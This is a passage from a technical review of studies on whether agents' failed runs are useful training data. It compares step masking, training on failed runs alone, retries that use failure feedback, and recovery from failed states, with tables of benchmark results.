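|---|---|
| None | 7.0% |
| Failed runs | 28.5% |
| Failed runs, harmful steps masked | 29.7% |
| Passed runs | 30.9% |
| Passed and failed runs | 28.5% |
| Passed and failed runs, harmful steps masked in the failed runs | 32.2% |
| Passed and failed runs, harmful steps masked in both | 29.4% |

A model trained only on failed runs came within 2.4 points of one trained only on passed runs, so the failed runs were very useful for training. But adding them to the passed runs without masking lowered the score, whereas adding failed runs in Terminal-World raised it. This may be because Terminal-World's tests reject more finished work, so more of its failed runs are good examples. The tasks, student models and amounts of data also differ, so the contrast is only weak evidence for this explanation.

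Masking the harmful steps in failed runs turned the loss into a gain of 1.3 points over passed runs alone (95% interval 0.4 to 2.3). This fits the idea that failed runs mix good steps with bad ones. In the last row, masking harmful steps in the passed runs as well removed the gain, which is harder to explain. Some of those steps may have been part of a successful recovery, or the drop may partly reflect variation between training runs. Slinko and colleagues did not test masking randomly chosen steps, which would have shown how much the critic's choices mattered.

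Their labels are more direct evidence of whether the steps were correct. The critic marked only 7.1% of the steps in failed runs as harmful, compared with 4.1% in passed runs. But when they checked the critic against 444 steps they had labeled by hand, it had found 28% of the harmful steps, and 40% of the steps it marked as harmful were not. If those error rates apply to the failed runs, about 15% of the steps in those runs were harmful. After reading 20 runs themselves, they estimated that up to 24% of the steps in failed runs were mistakes.

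Most steps in these failed runs were therefore not harmful, which supports the first part of Cheng and colleagues' explanation. The steps that were not harmful include unnecessary ones, such as repeated searches, so this does not show that most steps were useful.

*Let It Flow* describes a simpler rule that needs no critic. ROME's developers give zero weight to any step in which a tool call causes an error, such as a syntax error or a timeout. *Agentic-R1* (2025) applies a similar rule to code that fails to run and also masks the wrong reasoning that comes before a correction.

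Masking by error message catches commands that crash, which are not always the steps that are wrong. In version B, the faulty date filter runs without an error message, so the model would still be trained to imitate it. If the agent made a reasonable guess about a file's location and got an error, the rule would mask that step even though the error was informative.

ROME's error masking is also weak evidence about failed runs. Its developers applied it to a curated collection that had already passed several quality filters. ROME scored 24.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 after a full training program that included over a million runs and a stage of reinforcement learning, so the score does not isolate the mask's effect. The method assumes that a run can contain both good and bad steps, but even if it worked, that would not show how common either kind is in failed runs.

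### Training on failed runs alone

Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, trained student models only on failed runs. Their setting is close to Terminal-World's, with the same teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2, and the same agent software. Unlike Cheng and colleagues, they required a reference solution to pass each task's tests. The scores are averages of three trials on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

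| Training data | 8B student | 32B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 3.4% |
| 8.1k passed runs by Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.6% | 15.4% |
| 2.5k failed runs by DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.5% | 16.1% |
| 1.7k passed runs by DeepSeek-V3.2, without error messages | 7.9% | 19.1% |
| 8.1k passed runs by DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.5% | 20.6% |

The 32B student trained on failed runs scored slightly higher than the one trained on more than three times as many passed runs from Claude. The difference was about two successes in 267 attempts, so the two students are best treated as equal. Claude was the strongest agent of the four teachers, but its runs were the least effective training data. They averaged only 3.8 turns, and Claude rarely looked at a file before changing it.

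Passed runs from the same teacher make a fairer comparison. Both students did better when trained on only 1.7k of them than on 2.5k failed runs. The comparison is imperfect because the passed runs were on tasks that all four teachers solved without an error message, and those tasks are probably easier. Still, it suggests that a failed run by DeepSeek-V3.2 helped less than a passed one, particularly for the 8B student, which barely improved on its untrained score.

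Yang and colleagues think the larger student learned a way of working. They measure how often an agent inspects a file or folder before acting on it. It did so for 14.1% of actions in the failed runs and 13.4% in DeepSeek-V3.2's passed runs, but only 2.5% in Claude's. So at least one good habit was about as common in the failed runs as in DeepSeek-V3.2's passed runs.

That habit is evidence that some steps were sound, but the measure does not show whether the actions themselves were correct. In version B, the agent inspects the orders before filtering them and still gets the filter wrong. The training result shows that failed runs can help a large enough student, but not how many of their steps were correct.

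Another of their experiments shows that a model does worse when it isn't trained on good steps. In passed runs by DeepSeek-V3.2, they masked every step in which the agent only looked at something, so the 32B student could read those steps as context but wasn't trained to produce them. Its score fell from 20.6% to 13.8%. Some of this drop came from having fewer steps to learn from. But when they masked equal numbers of steps, masking inspections of files that the agent later used hurt performance more than masking other inspections.

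A whole-run penalty would go further than masking and make such inspections less likely. This evidence supports Cheng and colleagues' assumption that a model needs direct training on ordinary correct steps. But it comes from masking in passed runs, so it does not measure the harm of penalizing failed runs.

### Failures as context for another attempt

A failed run can also be useful as input to the model. In Liufu and colleagues' method, when the model fails a coding task, the system restores the original code and has the model try again, giving it the failed patch (the edits it submitted) and the test output. This copy of the patch has zero weight in the loss, but the failed run that produced the patch remains in training and usually incurs a penalty.

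| Training method | Solved on the first attempt | Solved within two attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9% | 36.3% |
| GRPO | 38.9% | 48.5% |
| Second attempts without information about the failure | 40.4% | 47.9% |
| Second attempts with the failed patch and test output | 41.7% | 52.8% |

The test output seems to have been the helpful part. When the fully trained model failed its first attempt, it succeeded on 17.0% of second attempts with no information about the failure, 15.7% with the failed patch alone, and 19.0% with both the patch and the test output. A failure can therefore be informative, but these results are not evidence that the failed run contained correct steps, because a completely wrong patch could still produce a useful error message.

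*FAILFORGE* (Lv, E and colleagues, 2026) uses failures more indirectly. A language model diagnoses why an agent failed a task five times and writes general advice for it. The agent then tries again with this advice. If it succeeds, a student model learns from the new run without seeing the advice. This method recovered 218 of 832 failed tasks, while five more unguided attempts per task recovered 119. A student trained on both the recovered runs and the original passed ones solved 66.2% of SWE-bench Verified, up from 59.6%.

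The student never imitates a failed run in this method, so its success does not depend on whether the failed runs had correct steps. Some of the gain came from the correct fix rather than the failures, because the model that writes the advice is given that fix. Without the fix, the student scored 64.2%.

Lv and colleagues also object to masking chosen steps, because a run can fail although no single step is clearly wrong. For example, an agent may overlook relevant code early on and later make its edits in the wrong order. Rahman and colleagues found similarly diffuse failures, in which a developer would have no obvious step to mask. But Slinko and colleagues got a gain from masking even with an inaccurate critic, so masking can be useful without finding every mistake.

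Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *ReTerm*, start the second attempt from where the failed run ended, with all its files and changes still in place. They had a 9-billion-parameter model attempt terminal tasks, saved the state of the machine after each failure, and asked a stronger model to continue. The stronger model knew that the attempt had failed but did not see the test results. The smaller model then learned from the successful continuations. Its own failed steps appeared only as context, and the loss covered only the stronger model's work:

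L = −Σ log π(yₜ | x, h, r, y₍<ₜ₎)

Here yₜ is a token of the continuation, y₍<ₜ₎ is the part of the continuation before it, x is the task, h is the record of the failed run, and r is a short instruction to recover. In version B, all 12 original steps would have zero weight, so the model would learn only from what followed, such as finding that sales from 31 December were missing and correcting the filter.

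In a second stage, which uses reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts to recover from its own recent failures. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 20.2% to 25.8% after learning from the continuations, and to 34.8% after the second stage. Ordinary GRPO reached 28.0%, solving six fewer tasks than the full method.

These scores show that failed runs are useful starting points for practice, but a model can learn as much from undoing a bad attempt as from finishing a good one. The stronger model's choices in the continuations could provide better evidence of which failed steps were useful, because Xie and colleagues tell it to preserve any useful progress and to decide which inherited work to keep, repair or discard.

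Continuations most often took 9 to 16 turns, about as long as a whole Terminal-World run, so most recoveries took more than one corrected command. The model spent some of those turns inspecting the inherited files and testing the result, as its instructions required. Comparing each continuation with a fresh attempt by the same model would show how much work the failed run had saved.
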